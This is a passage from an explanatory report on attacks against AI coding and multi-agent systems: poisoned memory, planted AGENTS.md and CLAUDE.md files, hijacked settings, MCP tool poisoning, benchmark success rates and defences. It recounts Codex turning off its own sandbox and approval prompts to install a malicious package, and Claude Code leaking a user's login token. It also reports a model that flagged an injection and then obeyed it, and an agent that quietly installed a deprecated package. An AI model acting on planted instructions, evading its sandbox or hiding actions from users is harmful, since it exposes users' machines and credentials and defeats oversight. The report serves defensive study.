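Many agents keep a memory, which holds notes that they write in one session and read in another. Suppose a company's bill-paying agent looks up a supplier's bank details in a directory that an attacker controls. If the agent uses the false account number once, the company loses one payment. If it also saves the number in its memory, it may send every later payment to that account, even after the directory's owner has fixed the directory, because the agent no longer needs to look the number up.

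A stored note may also give the account number without recording that it came from an outside directory, and the model may then treat the number as established. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* found that labels showing the source of stored material can make a model more cautious, but someone has to attach the label when the agent writes the note.

Settings determine which MCP servers the host starts, where it sends requests to the model and which actions need approval. An instruction file contains rules for the agent's work, usually on one project. `AGENTS.md` is a common format for these files, and Claude Code has its own version, `CLAUDE.md`. The agent reads the file at the start of a session and treats it as guidance from the user. A hostile instruction file works only if the model follows it, whereas the host applies a hostile setting directly.

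A user's approval can last across sessions too. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 disclosure about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When a user approves a project folder in one of these coding agents, the approval covers all future sessions, so the user may get no warning if the folder's contents later change. All three companies closed the report without a fix. Anthropic classed it as informative, OpenAI as informational, and Google as "Won't Fix". Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is by design.

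### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports an attack that began with an instruction file. The company sells monitoring software for AI agents, and that software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the instruction to install the package came near the end. No malicious code ran, and the researchers could not discover how the file had reached the folder.

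A web page may have put the instruction file in the Downloads folder. Operating systems usually block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they do not treat a text file as a program. Forever Security built a page that saves an instruction file to Downloads without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested the page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files by default without asking but show a notification, so a user might notice the file. Brave asked for approval. Nobody has shown that the real attacker used this route.

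The file does nothing until someone starts an agent where the agent will read it. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are probably companies, and a company would count even if only one employee did this, so the figure does not mean that half of all developers do. Forever Security also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, so an agent could visit a hostile page and download the file while nobody is watching.

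### From the file to the settings and back

The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, ran the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. The attack moved through the layers in a loop:

1. Reasoning: Codex reads the planted file and accepts its instructions as part of the job.
2. Execution: Codex adds an MCP server to its settings, which apply to the whole machine.
3. Tools: the new entry looks like an ordinary project tool, but its launch command installs the attacker's package.
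4. Later sessions: the user opens Codex in an unrelated project. Codex reads the same settings and launches the server, which runs the attacker's command again.

This loop first runs downward, as hostile text enters as instructions and the agent follows them by changing its tools. It then runs back upward, because the changed entry in the tool layer determines what the execution layer runs, even in folders that never contained the planted file. The reported attack made this upward step by running code, so the server did not need to send the model anything. A working MCP server in the same position could also supply tool descriptions and results, and so reach the reasoning layer a second time.

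Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. David explains that most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package only once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the file and ran the command, not how often the malware did damage. It is less clear what the malware would have done on the customer's machine, because David says the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the planted file started the installation with a macOS tool.

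Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. The sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed, and Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Forever Security as saying that the model wrote the option that switched them off itself, while David says that the file contained an instruction to use it. Both may be true, since the model has to write any command it runs. But if Codex bypassed the sandbox without an instruction to do so, a scan of the file would not have revealed that step.

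Deleting the planted file does not undo the attack, because the altered settings stay in place until someone removes them by hand (VPNLab.io, *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, 2026).

### The test on Claude Code

For Claude Code, Weizman and Samet demonstrated an attack using a `CLAUDE.md` they wrote themselves, rather than reconstructing a real attack. The file contained instructions to send model requests to an outside address, which it described as an internal company gateway. After Claude Code changed its address setting, it sent its requests to the researchers' server along with the user's login token. The researchers then used the token to authenticate to Anthropic's real service as the user.

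Their server could also reply in the model's place. In the next session, it could return tool calls, including commands to run on the user's machine, and Claude Code would treat them as its own model's decisions. The researchers had in effect replaced the model, so its ability to resist manipulation no longer mattered.

Published accounts differ on which step succeeded about half the time. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code changed the setting in about half of the attempts. David gives the same rate for leaking the token, and VPNLab.io for running the attacker's commands. The accounts probably describe one result at successive stages, because the first redirected request carries the token and the server can then reply with commands. These steps usually took a second session. Running code in the same session that read the file worked only about a fifth of the time.

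Claude Code was harder to mislead than Codex. It normally asks for approval before changing this setting, and it often refused. The change also applied to one project rather than the whole machine. But a stolen token lets an attacker log in from any computer, so a victim would have to replace the token as well as correct the setting. Because the two tests used different files with different aims, the gap between 90% and 50% only roughly measures the difference between the agents.

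### Whether there is anything to patch

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io, although both advise users to start their agents in a project's own directory. Forever Security did not expect a fix from either company. It argues that an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. The danger comes from trusting files in a folder that websites can write to as if the user had put them there.

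This is right about the model's behaviour. An agent that ignored instruction files would be much less useful, and the planted file looked like a legitimate one. The comparison with browsers is weaker, because a browser's job is to display pages, yet browser makers also warn users about suspected phishing pages. Similarly, an agent's makers could have it ask for confirmation before following a downloaded file, or forbid it to edit its own list of servers. These changes would not correct a mistake in the code, so "nothing to patch" may be accurate in the narrow sense, but there is still plenty the companies could do.

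### How packages and issues reach later sessions

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, demonstrated an attack that, unlike the Downloads attack, began in a tool. In *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), a malicious code package ran during a routine step that tidies a project's dependencies, checked whether Codex was in use and placed an instruction file, `AGENTS.md`, in the project's main folder. Every later Codex session in that project read the file. Its instructions claimed priority over the user's and had the agent insert long delays into the program it was writing.

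The package's code already had access to the developer's machine. By writing an instruction file, it could also alter the work that the developer asked the agent to do. The file would have remained even if the developer later removed the package, so its instructions could take effect long after they were written.

Text from strangers may reach an instruction file too. Singh, Yang and Chen's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), from Concordia University, tested coding agents on 696 hostile GitHub issues generated from six issues in two real open-source projects. Attacks targeting `AGENTS.md` had a 79% success rate. If an agent changes that file while working on one person's bug report, the change may affect everyone who later runs an agent on the project.

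Criminals already use settings to make attacks last. A developer's post, *i handed claude code the keys*, describes a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) that spread through npm packages. It added entries to the settings of coding agents and editors, so its code ran whenever a developer opened the project or started an agent session. Removing the package and clearing npm's stored copies left those entries in place. The security companies SafeDep, Sonar and StepSecurity each traced the same files.

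Google Cloud reports another real example, a malicious settings file in a folder presented as a coding challenge. Opening the folder in an editor such as Visual Studio Code caused an attacker's program to download and run. Security scanners missed the file for several days after someone first submitted it. Google has linked the file to an attacker it tracks.

In both cases, ordinary software applied the altered settings, so the attack did not depend on deceiving a model. The worm spread widely enough for several companies to study it, but it travelled from developer to developer through packages. It is therefore evidence that a compromise can persist in an agent's settings, but not that agents infect one another by exchanging messages.

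### From one agent to another

Developers often divide a large task among several agents. One may search the web, another plan the work and a third edit files. The first agent's output becomes part of the second one's context, so each agent receives text from other agents in roughly the same way as it receives text from its tools.

A compromise spreads between agents most directly through messages, but it can also spread through resources they share. If one agent saves a false account number in a common memory, another can retrieve it without the two communicating. Delegation gives the information more authority, because an agent is supposed to carry out tasks from its supervisor. If a single malicious server misleads ten agents directly, the compromise has spread between agents only if one agent's altered behaviour affects another.

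Security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for an attack that enters through one protocol and exploits trust between components to reach capabilities available through another. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports on chains that Mohiuddin demonstrated. A planted instruction enters one component, which passes it on as a normal work request, perhaps over a protocol for communication between agents. Every component can perform its usual function while the instruction travels to the last agent, which may have access to an MCP server that holds credentials or connects to a company's internal services.

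The report's Russian headline, that AI agents have learned to infect each other, overstates the report's evidence. Mohiuddin showed that such chains are possible, but Antipov reports no victims. Antipov also describes two flaws in MCP servers. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, let an attacker make the server contact internal or arbitrary outside addresses. Google rated it 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a Rapid7 server, let an attacker insert data into a database query and scored only 2.7. These server flaws show what a hostile request might achieve at the end of a chain, but not how readily agents forward such requests.

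### How the arrangement of agents affects spread

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that cross several agents. It first tried two existing attacks, which succeeded in up to 76.7% of tests on single agents. Neither attack led any of three multi-agent systems to carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, one of these systems, a hostile pop-up affected the agent that browsed the web, but its instruction did not reach the agents with more power.

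The researchers then designed an attack based on how the agents are connected. In their LangManus example, the browsing agent reads a web page containing what appears to be a legitimate part of the task and reports it to the supervisor. The supervisor passes it to the planner, which concludes that a system file needs deleting and assigns the job to the file manager. The browsing agent could not delete the file itself, but its report reached agents with the authority to have it deleted.

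Attacks of this type succeeded in 40–78% of tests across three frameworks and five arrangements of agents. On two existing applications, one for research and one for financial trading, the success rate was 85% across 20 scenarios. Dividing work among agents therefore stopped attacks that ignored the division, but gave much less protection against attacks designed with it in mind.

Liang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how contamination moves through a system. Each agent i has a contamination level T from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully contaminated), which changes at each step t:

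I_i(t) = (average of T_j(t − 1) over the agents j that feed agent i)^p

T_i(t) = T_i(t − 1) + (1 − T_i(t − 1)) · I_i(t)

I is the influence of the agents that supply agent i with information, and p is a number above 1 that weakens the effect of low contamination. With p at 1.4, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, a clean agent whose only source is fully contaminated reaches a contamination level of 1 in a single step. If it has two sources and one is clean, it reaches 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38. If three of its four sources are clean, it reaches about 0.14.

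In this model, a chain in which each agent depends on the one before is therefore fragile, while an agent with several independent sources is harder to mislead. But extra sources only slow the spread. If the two-source agent keeps receiving the same mixture, its level rises to about 0.61 after the second step and continues towards 1. The equations don't include recovery or the content of messages, although a real agent might reject a suspicious message or lose it when the conversation ends. The researchers use the model to choose a path for an attack, and it isn't based on measurements of how agents behave.

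Keeping the arrangement secret provided little protection, because the agents revealed enough about it in their answers to ordinary users. An attacker has to be able to question the system to learn the arrangement this way, so an internal company system with no public access would be harder to map, although an attacker might guess its structure if the developers had kept a framework's default. The researchers also built a prototype that adjusts how much agents trust each other, and it blocked 94.8% of the spread in preliminary tests.

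### Genuine senders that have been misled

Agents have good reason to rely on each other's work, since a planner that reread every page its browsing agent had visited would gain little from delegating the browsing. Liang and colleagues found that multi-agent systems often assume cooperation by default, and Antipov notes that a request from a trusted internal component may receive less scrutiny than outside input. A malicious instruction may also look more legitimate after passing through other agents. For example, a suspicious sentence on a web page can reach the file manager as a routine task from the planner.

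The receiving agent, or the software around it, can use a digital signature to check where a message came from and a list of permissions to check whether the sender has the authority to make the request. These checks would expose an impostor and stop a browsing agent from directly ordering another agent to delete files.

They would not have stopped the attack on LangManus, because the attacker in that study never impersonates an agent or interferes with the messages between them. The planner really did send the order and had the authority to do so. The request had passed from an agent that lacked this authority to one that had it, so a check at the last step would have found nothing wrong. Computer security has long called a program that is tricked into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy".

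The company with the false bank details would face the same problem if it used separate agents for purchasing and payments. The purchasing agent reads the attacker's account number in the directory and asks the payment agent to pay a real invoice. The purchasing agent's signature is valid and it is allowed to request payments of that size, but neither fact shows whether the account belongs to the supplier.

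The payment agent would need a record of what the request was based on. Such a record could show that the account number came from an outside directory, but only if each agent preserved it when summarizing or rewording the information. Even a complete record would not help if the company trusted the directory. Antipov recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and authorizing sensitive actions separately. For this payment, that authorization would have to check the account number against a source that neither the directory nor the purchasing agent could have changed.

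## How often the attacks succeed in tests

An attack success rate depends on what the testers count as a success. Suppose a poisoned tool description contains an instruction to send a password file to an attacker. Testers could record a success when the model writes the harmful call, when the execution layer dispatches it, when a request reaches the attacker's server, or only when that request contains the password. Measuring success at a later step gives a lower rate because attacks can fail at every step.

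Shaikh and Montaruli, who presented their study of agent frameworks in November 2026, recorded enough detail to calculate the attack success rate in several ways from the same 9,215 valid runs.

| What counts as success | Runs | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| The software dispatched a harmful call, or a request reached the attacker's server | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's server | 742 | 8.1% |
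| The request contained the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The study's main figure, 22.9%, is about eight times the share of runs with a confirmed theft. The study doesn't report how often the model wrote a harmful call that the software never sent, because it counted those cases as failed attacks.

### The decoy server

On 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios in 12 software configurations, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations used frameworks, and the twelfth, a baseline, used OpenAI's programming interface without one.

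In each run, the agent received a harmless task and could open a folder containing a planted secret. The agent was connected to a legitimate server, with five working tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server that supplied the attack. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attack was in a tool description. A decoy web server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request.

The researchers excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 combinations that they had to skip. The errors make little difference, since the overall success rate would be 22.4% if they all counted as failed attacks and 24.9% if they all counted as successes. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. When they repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result as before.

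Of the 2,113 successes, 1,371 left no trace on the decoy server, and nearly all of these could not have done so:

- In 1,067 runs, the agent put the decoy's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The test version of that tool recorded the call and returned a stock reply without contacting anything.
- In 290 runs, the agent opened a bait file, which involves no network traffic.
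- In 14 runs, the agent used a tool that the scenario's rules had forbidden.

A missing receipt is therefore weak evidence that a real attack would have failed. A real attacker running the malicious server would already have whatever the agent put in its call. But some calls may have contained only the decoy's address, which is not secret, and the published totals do not separate these from calls that contained the secret. If all 1,067 had contained it, the total would have been 1,322 thefts, or 14.3% of valid runs. The rate of theft in this test was therefore probably between 2.8% and 14.3%. The 22.9% figure covers a wider range of harmful steps, some of which would not have caused the user any loss by themselves.

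### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the study. The table shows nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
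| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, but the attack success rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much each developer invests in training models to resist such attacks. They did not test this, and they note that differences in how models process text may also contribute.

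A model can have a low attack success rate because it recognizes the attacks, or because it uses tools too badly to carry out the attacker's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently recognized many of the attacks, since it gave 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. The reason for DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less clear, because the researchers did not measure how often each agent completed its task when there was no attack.

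In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection in its text, then made the harmful call anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli call this pattern "narrate-then-comply". It can happen because a model's commentary and its tool calls are separate parts of its output, and the execution layer runs the call regardless of the commentary.

Grading agents only by their written answers is risky, because a tester who read only the commentary would have counted all four runs as successful defences. Four runs are too few to show how common the pattern is, and the study does not explain why the model both gave the warning and made the call.

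### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the 12 configurations had almost the same overall rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the OpenAI interface without a framework, at 25.3%, so adding a framework generally made little difference.

Shaikh and Montaruli compared the nine configurations with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the number of successes in each is from the number expected if all nine had the same success rate. The result was 3.30, with a p-value of 0.91, which means that if the rates were the same and the runs were independent, chance would produce differences at least this large 91% of the time. The runs were not independent, because the same models and scenarios recur in every configuration, so they use the test only as a description.

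The differences between configurations were larger for individual models than in the overall rates. The median gap between a model's best and worst results across the nine configurations was 10.2 percentage points, and the gap for Llama 4 Maverick was 36.5 points. The framework may therefore still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

The other three configurations differed for mechanical reasons:

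- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs stopped before the model received anything, and the study counted them as failed attacks. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is typical of the other frameworks.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks called for, and nothing from it reached the decoy server. The models still wrote the harmful calls, so a developer who connected AG2 to its tools differently could lose this protection.
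- smolagents (34.4%) has the model write Python code and presents the tools as Python objects. The researchers suggest that models trained to be careful with structured tool lists are less careful with tools in this form.

The test software may have made some frameworks look more alike than they are. When two tools had the same name, the connectors in LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents would have failed or dropped one of them, so the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool. A real user might have seen an error or kept the legitimate tool, so attacks in some of the 14 scenarios with reused names might succeed less often in practice.

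The code audit supports the broader finding that frameworks offer no deliberate protection. In the 11 frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli found no checks of tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length, and no comparison with earlier versions. Some frameworks have related features that serve other purposes. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it doesn't examine the description that led to the call. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage after an attack has misled the model. Pydantic AI checks that arguments have the right data type, but a hostile sentence passes this check because it is valid text. The framework vendors that the researchers contacted rejected their reports.

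These results may not apply to finished applications, whose makers can add their own checks or approval dialogs. *MCPSecBench* (2025), which tested 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor, found that the success of attacks from servers varied considerably between applications and models. Huang and colleagues likewise got different results from Claude Desktop and Claude Code when both ran the same model.

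### Single requests and known attacks

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, each agent handled a single request. Real users often work with an agent for hours and return to it the next day, which gives an attack more chances to take effect. Chu, whose survey covers research up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to the danger from a false account number in an agent's memory or a malicious entry in its settings.

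The 45 scenarios also came from published techniques and were the same for every model. Developers may have trained some models on similar attacks. If so, a low rate partly reflects familiarity, and the model might do worse against new attacks. A determined attacker could also adapt to a particular model, which a fixed set of scenarios does not test. These limits mostly suggest that the rates for the best models understate the risk, but the tests also left out an application's own checks and an attentive person, which could make real attacks harder.

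### Two earlier benchmarks

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report an attack success rate of 72.8% in *MCPTox*, the highest commonly cited figure in the earlier literature on tool poisoning. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and generated 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool description. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and recorded the tool calls each model wrote.

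The 72.8% success rate was for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the average over all the models and settings was 36.5%. The tool lists were real, but the researchers judged success from the model's output, so an attack could count as a success before a tool had done any harm. Models seldom refused, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the hostile instruction.

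In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether attacks had actual effects. Their 2,000 test cases use working tools, and after each run the researchers inspect the agent's workspace, for example to see whether a sensitive file has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli write that earlier benchmarks measured only whether the model produced a matching call, which is true of MCPTox but not of MSB.

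| | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack enters | Tool descriptions | Tool names, descriptions, arguments and results | Mostly tool descriptions |
| What counts as success | The model writes a harmful call to a trusted tool | The workspace shows that the attacker's aim was met | The software dispatches a harmful call, or a request reaches the decoy |
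| Average rate | 36.5% | 40.35% | 22.9% |
| Highest rate for a model | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 60.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 49.7% (Nova Pro) |

The studies used different models and attacks, and sometimes classified the same behaviour in opposite ways, so the bottom row does not show that agents became safer between 2025 and 2026. MCPTox counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because Wang and colleagues were studying attacks in which a trusted tool does the harm. Shaikh and Montaruli, however, counted 1,067 calls to the malicious server's tools as successes.

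Results for individual models show how much these choices matter. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, although the two teams may have used different releases of the model. GPT-4o-mini had similar rates in MCPTox (61.8%) and MCP Security Bench (58.6%), but only by coincidence. MCPTox tests only instructions in tool descriptions, and for that kind of attack GPT-4o-mini's rate in MCP Security Bench was 2.6%.

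The 40.35% average also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. The average gives equal weight to 12 types of attack, regardless of how many test cases each has. The most successful type, at 76.5%, uses a tool that requests information it does not need. In the paper's example, that information is the name of the language model, which many users would not mind revealing. Three of the 12 types rely on such requests, and the average without them is 34.6%. GPT-5 supplied the unnecessary information in 98.75% of tests, but when a malicious tool's reply contained instructions, it followed them in only 0.3% of tests for one type of attack and 1.3% for another.

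Both benchmarks found that more capable models were often easier to attack. With Qwen3-8B, for example, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate in MCPTox from 14.0% to 41.8%. Because a weak model may be safe only through incompetence, Zhang and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score:

score = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

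Attacks succeeded in 19.7% of tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 37.2% of tests on GPT-5. But Llama, the smaller model, completed only 34.1% of the users' tasks, while GPT-5 completed 84.3%. Multiplying each model's task completion rate by the share of attacks it avoided gives a combined score of about 27% for Llama (0.341 × 0.803) and about 53% for GPT-5 (0.843 × 0.628). This formula treats a completed task and an avoided attack as equally important, which would be wrong for an agent that handles payments.

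More capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are far more capable than any model in the two 2025 benchmarks, and they had the lowest attack success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's test.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

None of the three studies includes a model released after July 2026. The best evidence on later models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Anthropic's cards include results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

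Anthropic's models have kept improving on this benchmark. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate recorded until then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the benchmark.

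These rates allow for repeated attempts, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli's main figures come from one attempt per combination. Their 1.5% success rate for Opus 4.8 is therefore consistent with Gray Swan's 5.5%, although the attacks also differed. Repetition matters because an attacker who controls a tool can try again whenever the agent uses it.

An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat describes February 2026 results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

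If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.822^15 ≈ 0.95), and almost certainly within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was lower, so the attempts were not independent. Some attacks probably worked easily while others failed however often the attacker repeated them. The success rate for one attempt therefore can't reliably predict the risk from repeated attacks.

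The Decoder's headline refers to another result for Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. A sample of that size can't rule out a low success rate. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successes about one time in 20.

Web pages are also a different route of attack from tool descriptions, and all of these newer results are for one company's models. Many agents run on other developers' models, and attacks on Nova Pro succeeded more than 100 times as often as attacks on Fable 5.

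### Exposed servers and malicious servers

All these success rates are for cases where the attacker's material has already reached the agent. Estimating the risk to an ordinary user also requires knowing how often agents connect to malicious or compromised servers. The available surveys instead count servers with weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. That count can include legitimate servers and miss malicious ones that are well secured.

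In an article for The Hacker News, OX Security analysed 15,465 listings from five public registries. The listings contained 5,095 different hostnames (the addresses at which clients reach servers). About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six, or about one hostname in 850, were on expired domains that anyone could take over for $4 to $12 a year.

Another 0.45% of hostnames, or about 23, used consumer services that make a program on a personal computer available over the internet. OX Security also reports that 15.6% of hostnames led to computers outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. A server's location may matter to a company with rules about where its data can go, but it is not evidence of bad intent. A company in Geneva might have the same concern about servers in the United States.

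OX Security says the registries do not review servers before listing them. Reviewing published code would be of limited use for remote servers anyway, because the operator can run different code. The survey therefore cannot show that the remaining servers are safe, and it does not include a count of malicious ones.

A separate survey, cited by Shaikh and Montaruli, found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers required no authentication, so anyone could use them. This may be sensible for a public weather service, but it could be disastrous for a server that can read a company's database, as the breach at Chainstack suggests.

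Shaikh and Montaruli treat the 40.55% figure as a sign that their scenario, a malicious server working alongside legitimate ones, is realistic, but it is weak evidence. Authentication lets a server check who is calling but does not show the caller whether the server is malicious, and an attacker can easily require a login. Multiplying 40.55% by the 22.9% success rate gives about 9%, but that does not estimate anyone's risk, because most servers without a login may never send an agent anything hostile.

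Abandoned servers pose a different risk, because their developers were honest but no longer fix flaws. Zorz describes research by Glow Labs, which examined records of coding sessions in which an AI agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for it. The 98% does not show how often agents choose abandoned servers, because Glow Labs examined only sessions that involved one.

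The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted were still downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times after July 2025, though automated systems probably account for many of those downloads. Glow Labs also found four serious flaws in a set of reference servers that their maintainers had archived in May 2025. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who plants an instruction that the agent reads can use the flaw to run any command on the user's machine, even though the user approved only web browsing.

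The attack still depends on the model following the planted instruction, so a success rate from the tests would be relevant here. The flaw makes a successful attack much more damaging. By November 2026, Glow Labs had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

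## Defences, their tested limits and who is expected to apply them

Each defence tries to remove one of the five conditions for harm: the attacker controls what a tool supplies, that content passes upward, a higher layer accepts it, the agent has permission to do damage, and no barrier stops it. Removing any one condition prevents the harm, so several imperfect defences can protect an agent well, provided they do not all fail in the same cases.

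| Defence | Condition it tries to remove | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, signing and pinning | The attacker controls the tool | Publishers, registries, hosts |
| Scanning descriptions | Hostile text reaches the model | Hosts, frameworks |
| Training models | The model accepts it | Model developers |
| Isolating servers from one another | One server's text reaches another server's tools | Hosts |
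| Sandboxes and least privilege | The agent or server has permission to do harm | Hosts, companies, server operators |
| Human confirmation | Nothing stops the action | Hosts, users |

### Vetting, signing and pinning

Vetting means examining a server before anyone uses it. It works best for local servers, whose code a reviewer can read, and it covers only the version the reviewer saw.

A signature lets a host check who published a server. The publisher signs the package or the tool definitions with a secret key, and the host verifies the signature with the matching public key. This would expose an impostor's copy of a well-known server, but it would not detect malicious code added by the real publisher. The developer of postmark-mcp added the malicious code to the package himself, so he could have signed that version too.

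Pinning is meant to detect changes to a tool description after the user approves it. The host computes a fingerprint of the approved text and compares every later version with it. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning and found it in none of the frameworks they audited, but they did not test how well it works. It should detect any rug pull that alters a description, but it cannot detect one that alters only the server's code or its results.

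Pinning an MCP server to a single release does not always pin its dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that one such server at the network-security company Corelight ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP developer kit.

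The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which ignored the project's lock file, a record of the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency, and used a looser list instead. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions the public registry then offered. For one release, it did this about every two days. Each rebuild is another chance to download a hijacked package, which may be online for only minutes or hours.

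Corelight found drift, not an attack. But malicious code in any of those packages would have run with the server's credentials, and the servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. The 35 are not a random sample, so the proportion elsewhere may differ.

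Corelight then froze five servers properly. It fixed each to an exact version of the source code, installed it once from a lock file with fingerprints, launched it directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed.

However, frozen code goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who led the work, checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A company that freezes its servers without similar checks and updates lowers its risk from malicious updates but raises its risk from unrepaired flaws. Pinning also doesn't protect against a server that was malicious from the start, such as the fake tools for crypto exchanges.

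### Scanning descriptions

A scanner checks tool descriptions when the host loads them and rejects suspicious ones before the model receives them. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner applies fixed rules without a language model. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%).

At that rate, an agent with 50 harmless tools would produce between three and four false alarms. How many alarms point to real attacks depends on how common poisoned descriptions are, which nobody has measured. If one description in 100 were poisoned, a scan of 10,000 descriptions would flag about 44 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 713 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 6% of the alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the 44.4% counts scenarios, some of which contain several descriptions, but it shows why users might soon ignore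 the warnings.

The detection rate could also fall in practice, because the scenarios were fixed, while a real attacker can run a public scanner on a description before publishing it. Shaikh and Montaruli call scanning a partial control and recommend combining it with change detection and checks on results.

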